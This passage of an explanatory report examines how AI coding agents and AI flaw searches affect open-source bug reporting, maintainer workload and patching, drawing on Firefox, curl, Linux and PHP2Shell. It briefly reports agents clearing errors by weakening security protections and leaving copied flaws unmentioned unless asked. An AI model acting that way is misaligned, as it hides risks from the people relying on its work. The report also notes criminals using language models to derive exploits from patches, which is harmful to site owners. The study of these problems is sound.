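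The harm in the model comes entirely from the lost engagement. If developers use agents but their users still deal with libraries directly, the formulas predict 16% more libraries built, 5% higher average quality and no change in the number published.

Koren and colleagues also calculate that, with 70% of users working through agents, the average reward per user could fall by only about 11% before developers started building fewer libraries. To stay within that limit, agent users would have to bring developers at least 84% as much reward as direct users do, or developers would have to get at least 84% of their reward from sources that don't depend on how people use the library, such as grants or company contracts. The paper suggests that AI companies could share subscription revenue with maintainers according to how often their agents use each library, much as music-streaming services pay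 musicians.

### Doubts about the model

The model's main prediction assumes that all of a developer's reward comes from direct users, which is untrue of much open-source software. Koren and colleagues cite a survey estimating that organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly through their employees' work. A company that pays its staff to maintain a library because its own products need it has little reason to stop when outside users ask fewer questions. Koren and colleagues argue that such funding falls well short of 84% in many parts of open source. If so, the libraries most at risk are those that one person or a small team maintains for reputation or occasional income.

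The model also includes the benefit of attention but not the work it creates, since the cost of publishing and maintaining a library is the same however many people write in. Answering a question that the documentation already answers takes a maintainer's time and reveals no defect. If agents handle such questions, the maintainer has more time for real problems. If the cost in the model also fell by 70%, the number of published libraries would not change, because it depends on the ratio of reward to cost. A saving that large seems unlikely because the cost includes packaging and documentation, but even a smaller one would reduce the decline.

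Some of the model's values are rough guesses. Koren and colleagues found no direct estimate of how easily users switch between libraries, for example, so they borrowed one from a study of video games.

The model's more important omission for security is that a library's quality never changes after its developer builds it. Real libraries improve as people report failures and maintainers fix them. The model can therefore offer a possible reason why maintainers give up, but it can't predict how many defects would remain in a library whose maintainers stay but hear less from users.

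### Bug reports in popular projects

*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports to 101 popular open-source projects from January 2024 to September 2026 and found that the overall volume stayed roughly stable. If agents were already causing users to stop reporting bugs on a large scale, the volume should have fallen.

To choose the projects, the researchers listed the 100 GitHub projects with the most stars (a sign of users' approval) in each of eight programming languages. They kept active projects that had received between 500 and 4,000 reports, requests and questions over the whole period. They then randomly selected 100 of the 376 that qualified and added the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Two AI models independently classified the reports, and three people resolved the disagreements.

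Reports with known or suspected AI involvement rose from 0.7% of all reports in 2024 to 1.9% in 2025 and 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. In most of them, a person had run into the problem and used AI to diagnose it, suggest a fix or write the report. The table leaves out 96 reports in which maintainers only suspected AI involvement.

| | No known AI involvement | AI helped with a defect that a person found | AI-found |
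|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reports | 117,918 | 2,508 | 396 |
| Came from ordinary use | 65.7% | 70.1% | 13.9% |
| Came from reading the source code | 5.6% | 6.7% | 51.5% |
| Contained nearly all the information needed | 33.8% | 50.0% | 56.3% |

In these projects, people who run into failures remain the main source of bug reports. About two-thirds of the reports without known AI involvement came from ordinary use. Maintainers received only 23 AI-found reports in 2025 and 372 between January and September 2026, but even in that last month such reports made up less than 3% of the total.

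These results are good evidence against a collapse in reporting, but they can't rule out a gradual decline relative to use. Liu and colleagues counted reports without measuring how much people used the projects. If use grew by half while the number of reports stayed level, users would be sending a third fewer reports per hour of use. This could be because they reported fewer of the problems they met or because the software had become more reliable. The two-thirds figure also covers the whole period, so it doesn't show whether the share from ordinary use was falling by the end. Because the researchers excluded projects with fewer than 500 items, they may have left out some whose users had stopped reporting problems.

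Two other studies also found no large change. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compared open-source projects before and after they adopted AI coding tools and found no reliable change in the number of issues labelled as bugs. However, the comparison is based on when a project's own developers adopted AI, and its users may have started using AI much earlier or later. *Augmentation with Dilution* (Zhang, 2026) concludes that coding agents are changing who takes part in open-source projects without displacing human contributors. This is reassuring about contributors, but most users never contribute to the projects they use.

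These findings can't be extended to little-used software. The median project in the study by Liu and colleagues had 50,500 stars, whereas about 92% of the roughly 125 million GitHub projects in the data that Koren and colleagues used had never received one. A popular project can lose most of its reporters and still receive reports of every common failure, but a small one may have had only two or three people who ever reported a problem.

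### What maintainers do with the reports

Many user reports do not describe defects. In the study by Liu and colleagues, maintainers reached a clear verdict on 68,773 reports. They confirmed 45% of those that came from ordinary use, compared with 79% of those that came from reading source code. Users often report intended behaviour or problems caused by their own mistakes. This supports the view that maintainers would benefit from fewer reports, provided that the ones that disappear are mostly mistaken.

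AI involvement made reports more complete but not more accurate. When Liu and colleagues compared reports to the same project in the same quarter, maintainers confirmed about the same share whether or not AI was involved. But reports in which AI helped reproduce the failure had more than twice the odds of confirmation, after adjusting for differences such as the project and the date. Using AI to write the text made no clear difference.

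Among AI-involved reports with a clear verdict, the confirmed share rose by about 5 percentage points per quarter. Part of that rise may be because maintainers dealt with the most convincing reports first, which would make the confirmed share higher than if every report had a clear verdict. The share of reports without a clear verdict rose from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026.

Maintainers give AI-found reports much less attention. Fewer than one in five received a reply within 30 days. Maintainers took an average of 0.93 actions, such as testing the claim or suggesting a fix, on each AI-found report, compared with 2.00 on reports without known AI involvement and 2.18 on reports in which AI had helped a person. Of the 160 AI-found reports closed within 90 days, 96 never received a clear verdict, and 71 of those had no comments.

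Liu and colleagues suggest that maintainers have little incentive to investigate when a report describes no harm to a real user and nobody is available to answer questions. A person who writes "I can't book a room for 29 February" is describing a problem they ran into and can answer questions about it. An AI's report of the guesthouse's missing ownership check might describe a far more serious problem and still go unread. If AI reports gradually replace user reports, the total number of reports could stay level while maintainers act on fewer of them.

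The researchers' own submissions suggest that careful reporting can overcome this. They sent maintainers 53 reports of defects that AI had found through fuzzing. They tested each defect on the latest version of the software, included the exact steps to trigger it and had a person ready to answer questions. Maintainers had confirmed about 70% of the reports by the time of writing and rejected only two. It isn't quite fair to compare other AI-found reports with these, because fuzzing usually produces a crash that a maintainer can see at once, while a flaw suspected from reading code takes longer to check.

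### Faults that an agent works around

Suppose the guesthouse's calendar code is correct but relies on a library that mishandles 29 February. The owner pastes the error message into his coding agent, which could trace the fault to the library and draft a report to its maintainers. It could also add a special case for that date, switch to another library, or copy the library's code into the site and edit the copy. Any of those changes would satisfy the owner within minutes, but the library would keep its defect and other sites that use it would break in the same way.

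Studies that count reports can't measure how often users work around a problem without reporting it. Liu and colleagues counted only filed reports and found a stable total. That could mean that few users work around problems silently, or that many do but growing use has produced enough new reports to make up for the missing ones.

Long before coding agents existed, programmers often worked around a fault in a library by patching their own copy without reporting the fault. But finding a workaround could take hours, and asking the maintainers was sometimes easier. If an agent can find a workaround in a few minutes, fewer people will need the maintainers' help.

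The loss would matter most for rare defects. Suppose one in ten affected site owners used to report a fault, and agents now silently resolve nine in ten of the cases owners would have reported. Only one failure in a hundred then leads to a report. If a defect breaks 200 sites, the maintainers can expect two reports instead of twenty. One clear report is enough, and they still have an 87% chance of getting at least one. If a defect breaks only ten sites, their chance of hearing about it falls from 65% to 10%.

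Agents may not report flaws unprompted, since the models Sun and colleagues tested rarely mentioned flaws they had copied unless asked. A workaround can itself be dangerous. When agents in the audit by Deng and colleagues cleared an error by weakening a protection, they replaced a fault that users would have noticed with one that nobody would notice.

But agents also make it easier to send a good report. In 42% of the AI-assisted reports where Liu and colleagues could tell how people had used AI, it had suggested a fix. These people had a possible fix and still wrote to the maintainers. The reports don't show how many others applied a suggested fix without reporting the problem, and people who write to famous projects are probably more public-spirited than average. The guesthouse owner would be unlikely to report the problem even with an agent's help, because he would have to learn that the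 library exists and care whether the problem affects other people's calendars.

To measure silent workarounds, a company that runs a coding agent could count the sessions in which the agent attributes a failure to a library and check how many lead to a report. Outside researchers could search public code for comments that describe a workaround, then look for a matching entry in the library's list of known bugs. They would miss workarounds without comments, and they would have to exclude defects that somebody else had already reported.

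## Machine search for flaws in place of user reports

An AI system can search for flaws even in a program that nobody uses. It can also find flaws that honest users would never run into, such as the guesthouse's missing ownership check. In 2026 the maintainers of several famous programs published detailed accounts of such searches, which found more real flaws than some maintainers could comfortably handle.

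### How a search works

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, spent a few years asking AI models to read risky code and point out vulnerabilities, but too many of the answers were wrong. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the later improvement to better models and to a harness, software that lets a model run code as well as read it. On the guesthouse's site, a search of this kind would go roughly as follows:

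1. Someone picks a file, such as the code for the booking page, and tells the model that it contains a bug. The model's job is to find the bug and build a test that demonstrates it.
2. The model reads the code and forms a hypothesis, for example that the server never compares the booking's owner with the logged-in guest.
3. It writes a test. On a private copy of the site, the test creates two guests, logs in as one and requests the other's booking.
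4. It runs the test. If the server refuses the request, the model drops the hypothesis or revises it.
5. The harness compares whatever survives with known bugs and merges duplicates.
6. A person checks the result, judges how serious it is and passes it to whoever will write the patch.

Telling a model that a bug exists can lead it to report one that isn't there, so the search depends on the test to catch false reports. In programs written in C or C++, the test can show clearly whether a memory error occurred, because developers can build a version of the program that stops when it accesses memory it shouldn't. The missing ownership check doesn't stop the program, and it is a flaw only if guests aren't supposed to see each other's bookings. If the site served travel agents who manage their clients' bookings, the same code might be correct.

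Tests can also be wrong. In the bug reports that Liu and colleagues studied, maintainers rejected 23.5% of the AI-generated tests meant to reproduce a bug, compared with 5.1% of the other tests.

### Flaws that a search can reach

Mozilla's search found bugs that were 15 and 20 years old, some of them in code that fuzzing tools had tested for years. It was especially useful for finding flaws that could let an attacker escape the sandbox, the restricted part of the browser that handles web pages, because fuzzing seldom finds those. Records of failed attempts showed that the model repeatedly tried one line of attack that Mozilla had blocked with an earlier design change.

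Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program and library with an estimated thirty billion installations. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that AI tools, unlike older analysers, can detect when a comment contradicts the code beside it, when the code breaks the published rules of an internet protocol, and when it misuses another project's library. They can also examine versions of curl for systems on which he can't run other tools.

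Most of these abilities rely on a written statement of what the code should do. The model makes more mistakes when it has no such statement or doesn't use it. In May 2026 a search of curl produced five supposedly confirmed vulnerabilities, but three were behaviour that curl's documentation already describes. People make this mistake too. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, most reports to the kernel's security team are about ordinary bugs and come from people who don't know the kernel's threat model, which sets out what the kernel protects and against whom.

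The guesthouse has no threat model, only the owner's original request. An AI model can easily infer that bookings are private, but it would have more trouble telling whether a cleaner's account should show guests' telephone numbers, so somebody has to ask the owner.

### What the searches found in 2026

Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* describes how Anthropic's security researchers searched Firefox for flaws early in the year and sent Mozilla a small test with each security report. Mozilla then built its own harness and ran it with several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had at first given only to selected organisations. Someone with access to Mythos Preview also searched curl for flaws on Stenberg's behalf. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of June 12, 2026 covers a week-long review by the security firm Trail of Bits in cooperation with OpenAI.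 His *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes the results of an Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects.

| Search | Findings | Maintainers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, by Anthropic, early 2026 | 112 bugs | 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high severity |
| Firefox, by Mozilla with Claude Mythos Preview, April | 271 security bugs fixed in one release | 180 high severity, 80 moderate, 11 low |
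| curl, with Claude Mythos Preview, May | 5 claimed vulnerabilities | 1 confirmed, low severity |
| curl, by Trail of Bits with OpenAI, June | 22 issues | 1 treated as a vulnerability by 12 June |
| curl, by Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November | 45 claimed vulnerabilities | 5 confirmed, all low severity; 36 ordinary bugs |

The Firefox and curl results are not directly comparable as measures of how well the searches worked. Mozilla's figure of 271 includes only bugs that it fixed, not suspected bugs that the harness or an engineer rejected, whereas the curl figures start from the raw claims. The two projects also judge severity differently. Mozilla assumes that certain memory errors are exploitable without trying to build an attack, although it adds that one such bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox. The curl team wants to see a realistic way for users to come to harm, and it made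 that standard stricter during the autumn. Curl is also much smaller than a browser, and other AI tools had already led to between two and three hundred fixes there in the previous eight to ten months.

Stenberg concluded in May that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. But in September Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find a flaw in curl that the team rated high severity, only the third with that rating since 2021. A service that usually finds trivial flaws can still be worth running for one this serious.

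Mozilla groups the Firefox bugs it finds itself, with as many as 154 in a single CVE record. Before Mozilla explained this, SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* pointed out that only three CVE records credited Claude and inferred that many of the 271 were minor.

Mozilla says that an elite human researcher could have found all 271, and Stenberg has seen no AI report of a new kind of vulnerability. The difference is in how many flaws are found. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026, 41 of them reported by people outside Mozilla. It hasn't published what the computing cost, but more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Even Anthropic's first batch had required several engineering teams and something like an emergency response, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*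 (2026), and Mozilla has more staff than most open-source projects.

The Linux kernel shows a similar jump. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reproduces figures from Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's main developers. Vulnerabilities found per release stayed at around 500 or lower for about two years, then rose to about 1,200 for version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for version 7.2. The magazine attributes the increase to AI, and many of the flaws may be years old. According to TechSpot (2026), the vast majority of the recorded flaws are low priority or affect obsolete drivers and features.

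### What happened at curl

In April 2019 the curl project started a bug bounty, which pays people who report vulnerabilities. By 2025 people were submitting so many plausible but false AI-written reports that fewer than 5% of all submissions described a real vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), who found the false reports exhausting to refute, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the rewards would stop on 31 January 2026.

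The project also moved its reports from HackerOne, a company that manages them for software makers, to GitHub. Stenberg (2026) admitted in *curl security moves again* that this was a mistake, and the project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without offering rewards.

Reports from then on were much better. In a series of posts that includes *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg wrote in April that the team was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before the flood of AI reports. Many of the rest described real bugs that weren't security problems. The number of reports had doubled since 2025.

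Ending the bounty probably discouraged some people from sending junk, but it can't be the main reason for the improvement. When Stenberg asked other maintainers, people from 27 projects, including Firefox, which still pays rewards, told him they had seen the same trend. The improvement more likely came from better models and harnesses.

Better reports did not make the maintainers' lives easier. By late May curl was receiving more than one a day, and Stenberg's wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his working hours. The team then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg describes the relief in a post written as the break ended, part of a series that includes *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). One person emailed a report anyway, which he ignored, and no emergency arose. The team was also lucky that Tong's report of the serious flaw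 arrived on 15 September, when somebody was there to confirm it within hours.

curl's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and on 26 October the curl team began handling minor vulnerabilities in public so that more people could help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them. By then he was describing the problem as "high volume, high quality". In April he had expected the team to publish nearly 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but by November it had confirmed 81.

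### Why judging reports became the bottleneck

A true report takes a maintainer more time to handle than a false one takes to refute. Stenberg has to verify the claim, assess its importance, write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code, write a public advisory and discuss it all with the finder and his colleagues. If 100 reports used to contain fewer than five vulnerabilities and 200 now contain about 32, the team has more than six times as many to fix.

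Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation, which supports open-source projects, told Axios that a report can take a maintainer two to eight hours. At one report a day, that is 14 to 56 hours a week, often unpaid. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* also describes people who let an autonomous agent find and submit bugs and then can't answer maintainers' questions.

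AI tools now do some of the work. Stenberg says they usually supply a good test, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a report to produce. But their reports run to hundreds of lines, and the tools are bad at telling vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. Of OSS Scanner's 45 claims, 41 were real vulnerabilities or bugs, so maintainers could not dismiss the list. When Stenberg wrote about it, they had not yet fixed 11 of them. Some of the suggested patches were nearly right, but most of the fixes needed human work.

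Several people often report the same flaw. Willy Tarreau, a long-time Linux kernel developer, wrote in a comment reposted by Willison (2026) that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day. He said that most were correct and that the team had brought in more maintainers, but that duplicates, which he had never seen before, now arrived daily. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that maintainers spent their time sorting duplicates and pointing reporters to fixes that were weeks old, according to *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* (Tom's Hardware). The kernel's rules now direct people to send AI-found bugs straight to the relevant maintainers, with a verified test, instead of to the private security list.

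Other programmes have paused or restricted submissions. Several open-source projects followed curl's example and stopped taking reports for a time in the summer. Liu and colleagues write that HackerOne and Google also suspended some of their submission channels because of AI-assisted reports. Mozilla kept its bounty, but its *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) puts more weight on confirmed vulnerabilities and less on theoretical concerns.

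Maintainers overloaded with reports of AI-found flaws also have less time for the people who use the program. During their month off, curl's maintainers returned to features and documentation they had neglected. Stenberg observes that the AI reports tend to describe problems no user has ever run into, sometimes because triggering them requires a combination of options that nobody would choose. A user's report at least shows that the problem happens in practice.

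### Does anyone search little-used software?

Firefox, Linux and curl are among the most widely used programs in the world, so their experience is weak evidence about smaller software such as a guesthouse's booking site. Robinson estimated that a popular open-source project used to get two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. Anthropic's scanner is meant for critical projects. Maintainers of smaller projects told Axios they dreaded becoming the next target, which suggests that the surge in reports had not yet reached them.

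The Linux kernel offers some evidence that AI search can reach neglected code. Developers who proposed new reporting rules in a *Documentation* patch on the kernel mailing list wrote that AI-assisted review can be an efficient way to find bugs in rarely explored areas, though it overloads maintainers. Some of the flaws were in drivers so old that the maintainers deleted them, along with the kernel's support for ISDN, a digital telephone system. But people searched that code because it was part of Linux, and far fewer people are searching the code of booking sites.

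The audit by Deng and colleagues shows that the same methods work on small applications if somebody chooses to use them. Its four passes over 200 applications used 2.85 billion tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure and price text. That is about 14 million tokens per application, or 3.6 million for each pass. At an average of one dollar per million tokens, all four passes would cost $14 per application; at five dollars, they would cost $71. Prices vary widely by model, but either sum is probably less than a web designer would charge for a day. A single pass would cost less but would probably miss more flaws.

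Checking the results by hand would cost much more. The AI validation agent left an average of 6.4 candidates per application after filtering. An expert would need about 13 hours per application to check them at two hours each, the low end of Robinson's estimate.

The owner might be able to skip most of that. The two researchers rejected only 101 of the 1,287 candidates that the validation agent had passed, so if an owner handed the agent's list straight to his coding agent for repair, about 8% of the reported flaws would be false alarms. A repair might also introduce a new flaw, and the owner would never learn of any real flaws among the 838 candidates that the validation agent had discarded. For a site that would otherwise get no security check, that seems a reasonable trade-off.

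So the main obstacle is now that owners may not know they need a search, rather than its cost. Someone who has never heard of access control is unlikely to ask for one. The companies that run app-building platforms are better placed to help, because they hold the code and could scan every application before it goes online.

The security scan that Lovable added in April 2025 did not check whether a database's access rules were correct. In 2026, Crissy Field and *Handelsblatt* still found email addresses open to anonymous visitors in about a fifth of the Lovable projects they examined. This doesn't prove that scanning is useless, because some of the addresses may be meant to be public, some projects may be older than the scan, and the investigation could not count the exposures that the scan had prevented. A platform could measure the effect of scanning by scanning a random half of its new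 applications and having outsiders audit a sample from each half.

A thorough scan would also have to run without human review. If Lovable adds about 11,000 live applications a day, as estimated earlier, auditing each one as Deng and colleagues did would use roughly 157 billion tokens and flag about 70,000 possible flaws every day. No company could have experts check that many, so the platform would have to act on the automated results and accept some mistakes.

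### Whether search favours the defender

The security writer Bruce Schneier thinks that AI search favours defenders if they can write patches and get them to users quickly (*Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, 2026). Mozilla largely meets this condition. In April, Stenberg warned that attackers could run the same tools and find the same flaws before projects had the time or people to fix them.

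The duplicate reports that arrive daily on the kernel's list support his worry. If two honest researchers with different tools find the same flaw at about the same time, an attacker can probably find it too. Torvalds draws this conclusion and considers it pointless to treat AI-found bugs as secrets. So a maintainer who stops accepting reports, even for good reasons, can't assume that the unreported flaws will stay hidden.

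The guesthouse owner has one advantage over an attacker, which is that he can give an AI auditor all of his site's code, including the server code, where most access-control flaws are. An outsider usually sees only what the server sends to the browser, unless the owner has published the code, as the owners of all 200 audited applications had. But this advantage helps the owner only if he runs a search, and cheaper searches also make it more worthwhile for a thief to look at a site with only a few hundred addresses on it.

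## Why known vulnerabilities stay unpatched

Suppose a security researcher finds the missing ownership check on the guesthouse's site and tries to report it. The site may have no reachable owner, or the owner may be unable to read the code. If the flaw is in a library, a fix may already exist that nobody has installed. Installing a fix may also break something else.

### Programs finished in a week

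People often build a generated application in one short burst and then stop changing it. Half of the applications that Deng and colleagues collected went from first commit to last in about eight days or less, 68% within 30 days, and 85% within 90. The remaining 15% had a median of 0.58 commits a day, or about four a week, so somebody was maintaining those for at least three months.

Many of the short-lived projects are probably abandoned, but these figures don't prove it. A project that began a week before the researchers collected their data can't show more than a week of work, even if its owner maintains it for years afterward. An owner may also leave a program alone because it works, yet respond quickly to a warning. The best test would be to report real flaws to a few hundred owners and count how many fix them. Nobody appears to have published such a test for generated applications, and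 Deng and colleagues did not measure how the owners of the 182 vulnerable sites in their study responded.

Long-term studies are missing too. *Vibe Coding*, a research review from August 2026 (not the entry of the same name on Martin Fowler's site), found no data on the cost of maintaining such software over three to five years.

Abandonment is hard to measure even in ordinary open-source software, because many owners never mark an abandoned project as archived. *MALTA* (2026) tests ways of detecting abandoned packages. A score based on recent commits and releases ranked an active package above a declining one about 80% of the time. The full method rated 91% of archived projects as high risk, but also 55% of unarchived projects. Either many of those unarchived projects are abandoned or the method is too strict.

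Generated code gets maintained when it belongs to a project that people look after. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) followed 508 agent-written files and 508 human-written files from the same 100 projects for at least six months. The agent-written files received 1,543 later commits (about 3.0 per file), and the human-written files received 1,695 (about 3.3 per file). These results provide little evidence about an application that one person generated in a week.

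Reporting a flaw to an inactive project rarely achieves much. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) examined 28 research tools and found that active projects had closed a median of 16 issues, while inactive ones had closed none. The inactive projects had also received far fewer issues, a median of 2.5, compared with 22 for active ones.

### Owners who can't read the code

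If the researcher reaches the guesthouse owner, he will probably paste her message into his coding agent and accept whatever it changes. He could test the fix without reading the code by trying to open another guest's booking, but he would also need to know which other pages to test.

Hiring a programmer to fix a flaw in AI-generated software may help less than the owner expects. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) observes that such software often has no record of the requests and model versions that produced it, and that repeated regeneration leaves inconsistencies in the code. The programmer would have to work out what the code is meant to do before repairing it.

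Some owners of generated code would rather replace it than repair it. *Where Did the Variability Go?* (2026) cites studies in which people treated such code as disposable and regenerated it instead of maintaining it. Regenerating code may remove a flaw, but it may also reintroduce it, as sometimes happened when Deng and colleagues had an agent rebuild vulnerable features.

### Flaws inherited from libraries

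A program can become vulnerable without anyone changing it. Suppose the guesthouse's site uses version 4.1.2 of a login library, and its list of components specifies that exact version, a practice called pinning. The library's maintainers discover a vulnerability and release version 4.1.3 to fix it. The site keeps running 4.1.2 until somebody changes the list, installs the new version and restarts the site. Even if the list allowed any 4.1 version, the site would still run the old one until the next installation. Meanwhile, attackers can learn from the maintainers' announcement which version to look for.

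Deng and colleagues found supply-chain failures, a category that includes vulnerable components and exposed secrets, in 28% of the audited applications. They note that agents often leave dependency updates to the user. Experienced developers know to do this, but the guesthouse owner may not know that his site has dependencies.

Agents can also choose an old version from the start. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes that agents and people had proposed. Agents chose a version with an already known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases, and their changes made security worse overall. The risk adds up because programs have many dependencies. If an agent picked forty packages and each carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one known-vulnerable version would be about 63%.

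Agents' use of outdated packages is one of the easier problems to fix automatically. *YUL* (2026) describes a tool that checks the public registry for each package an agent selects and blocks any version that isn't the latest. Of the runs in which agents had chosen outdated versions, the tool moved 39 of 42 to the latest release with Anthropic's Opus model and 52 of 54 with a DeepSeek model. The latest release could still contain a new defect or malicious code. The tool also checks versions only while an agent is working, so packages in a program that nobody is working on will still become outdated.

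### AI-found flaws that wait for a patch

Before the owner of software that uses a library can update the library, its maintainers have to write the fix. The largest public record of how long this takes for AI-found flaws comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners use Claude Mythos Preview and other models to search important software. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of them (6%).

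Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number, in a passage that skybrian reposted. Many reports were still within the 90 days that its policy gives maintainers before it publishes the details, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded. The first reason stopped applying on 20 August to flaws reported by 22 May.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger after almost five months. Of 26,153 findings, only 2,736 had reached the ledger:

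| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, no confirmed fix | 2,096 |
| Fixed | 202 |
| Withdrawn or duplicate | 247 |
| Not yet reported | 191 |

About 9% of findings had a confirmed fix, excluding those that were withdrawn, duplicate or unreported. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, which would raise the share to about 18%. Garrity, of the security-data company VulnCheck, could not reconcile the two numbers. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, had already called the low patch count "weird" and criticised the company for withholding details.

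Slow patching only partly explains why known vulnerabilities stay unpatched. About nine in ten findings had not reached a maintainer, because people have to check them first. Some reports may also deserve a low priority. Of the flaws in the ledger rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Patching can be much faster when a project has paid engineers and controls its own releases, as Mozilla does.

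### Patches that nobody has installed

Even well-staffed organisations often leave available patches uninstalled. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. CyberScoop reports that the telecoms company Verizon studied data from more than 13,000 organisations and found that they fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. That median probably covers only completed fixes, so it understates the typical delay.

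Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that the data predates the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, so AI search can't explain the decline in patching. Organisations were already falling behind, even though they had somebody checking for missing patches, which a small business such as a guesthouse doesn't have.

Published figures for how quickly attackers exploit vulnerabilities vary widely. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a median of 80 days, CSO Online's *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates* (2026) cites a median of five days from the security company Rapid7, and Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* gives an average of minus seven days.

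| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | From publication of the CVE record to the first evidence of an attack, for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026 | Median 80 days, down from 120 in 2025 |
| Rapid7, in CSO Online | From publication of the flaw to its entry in CISA's catalogue | Median 5.0 days, down from 8.5 |
| Qualys | Time to exploitation, in a study of four years of patching records | Average −7 days |

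VulnCheck's median is long partly because its list includes old flaws that attackers have only now started to use. More than one in ten had been public for over four years. CISA's catalogue is more selective and had listed only 12 of the 61 flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use against its decoy servers. Qualys gets a negative average because attackers used some flaws before they were public. Among 52 prominent flaws it tracked closely, attackers had a working exploit for half before disclosure, and organisations took longer to fix 88% of them than attackers took to exploit them. All three companies sell security products, and prominent flaws are the most likely to attract fast attacks.

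These times also apply only to flaws that attackers use, which are a small minority. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 1.4 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities for every 100 new CVE records. It found evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 AI-found vulnerabilities, or 1.3%, so AI-found flaws don't seem unusually dangerous so far. Attackers used about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025, although the number of new records had grown sharply. The share of flaws known to be exploited may rise, because evidence of an attack often appears long after publication.

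An organisation therefore doesn't need to install every patch at once, but it needs to install some very quickly. CISA's guidance, which VulnCheck summarises, recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days, far faster than the 43-day median in Verizon's data. Attackers may soon need even less time. Google has reported that criminals use language models to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

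### Fixes that break something else

One of the most serious flaws of 2026 went unpatched for about two years because developers feared that fixing it would break other software. The flaw was in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, traces its discovery to a 2024 security audit. Every fix that PHP's developers considered risked breaking existing programs, giving attackers a new way to crash servers, or requiring changes to many extensions that other people maintained. Nobody knew of a way to take over a server with the flaw, so work on a fix repeatedly stalled.

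In August 2026, an outside review by AI companies drew serious attention to this flaw and a second one. Researchers at the security firm Calif used AI to help build attacks that could take control of servers, and the two flaws became known as PHP2Shell. The fixes came out on 21 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attack attempts came on 17 October and that mass activity began soon after the fixes were released. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

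Some site owners can't simply install a fix. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists corrected releases for PHP 8.2 to 8.5 and notes that versions 8.1 and older get no official fix. A site on one of those older versions has to upgrade, which may require changes to its own code. An owner who can't read that code has good reason to delay the upgrade.

The urgent patching that followed also caused problems. In November 2026, a series of outages hit large organisations, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues report the cause each organisation gave. Microsoft attributed its 11 November email outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. It did not say what the fix was for, but it ruled out AI as the cause. A network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the US for more than four hours on 13 November. JPMorgan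 Chase blamed a software bug for banking delays, and Apple blamed an internal update.

Only the outage at the National Security Agency (NSA) has a reported connection to AI-found flaws, and hurried patching is its reported cause. The agency said that an internal network had gone down during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including some at the NSA, had failed to restart after PHP patching. The government said it had no indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

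Owners must choose between installing a patch untested and leaving a known flaw open while they test it. A company can try the patch on a copy of its system first. The guesthouse owner may have only the live site, so he learns whether an update works when guests try to book.

### Does obscurity still protect small sites?

Attackers prefer flaws they can use many times. According to VulnCheck, a third of the newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, which people use to build and run websites. Most of those flaws were in add-ons for WordPress, the best-known such system. A working attack on a popular add-on gives access to every site that uses it, whereas an attack on the guesthouse's own booking code gives access to one site with a few hundred addresses.

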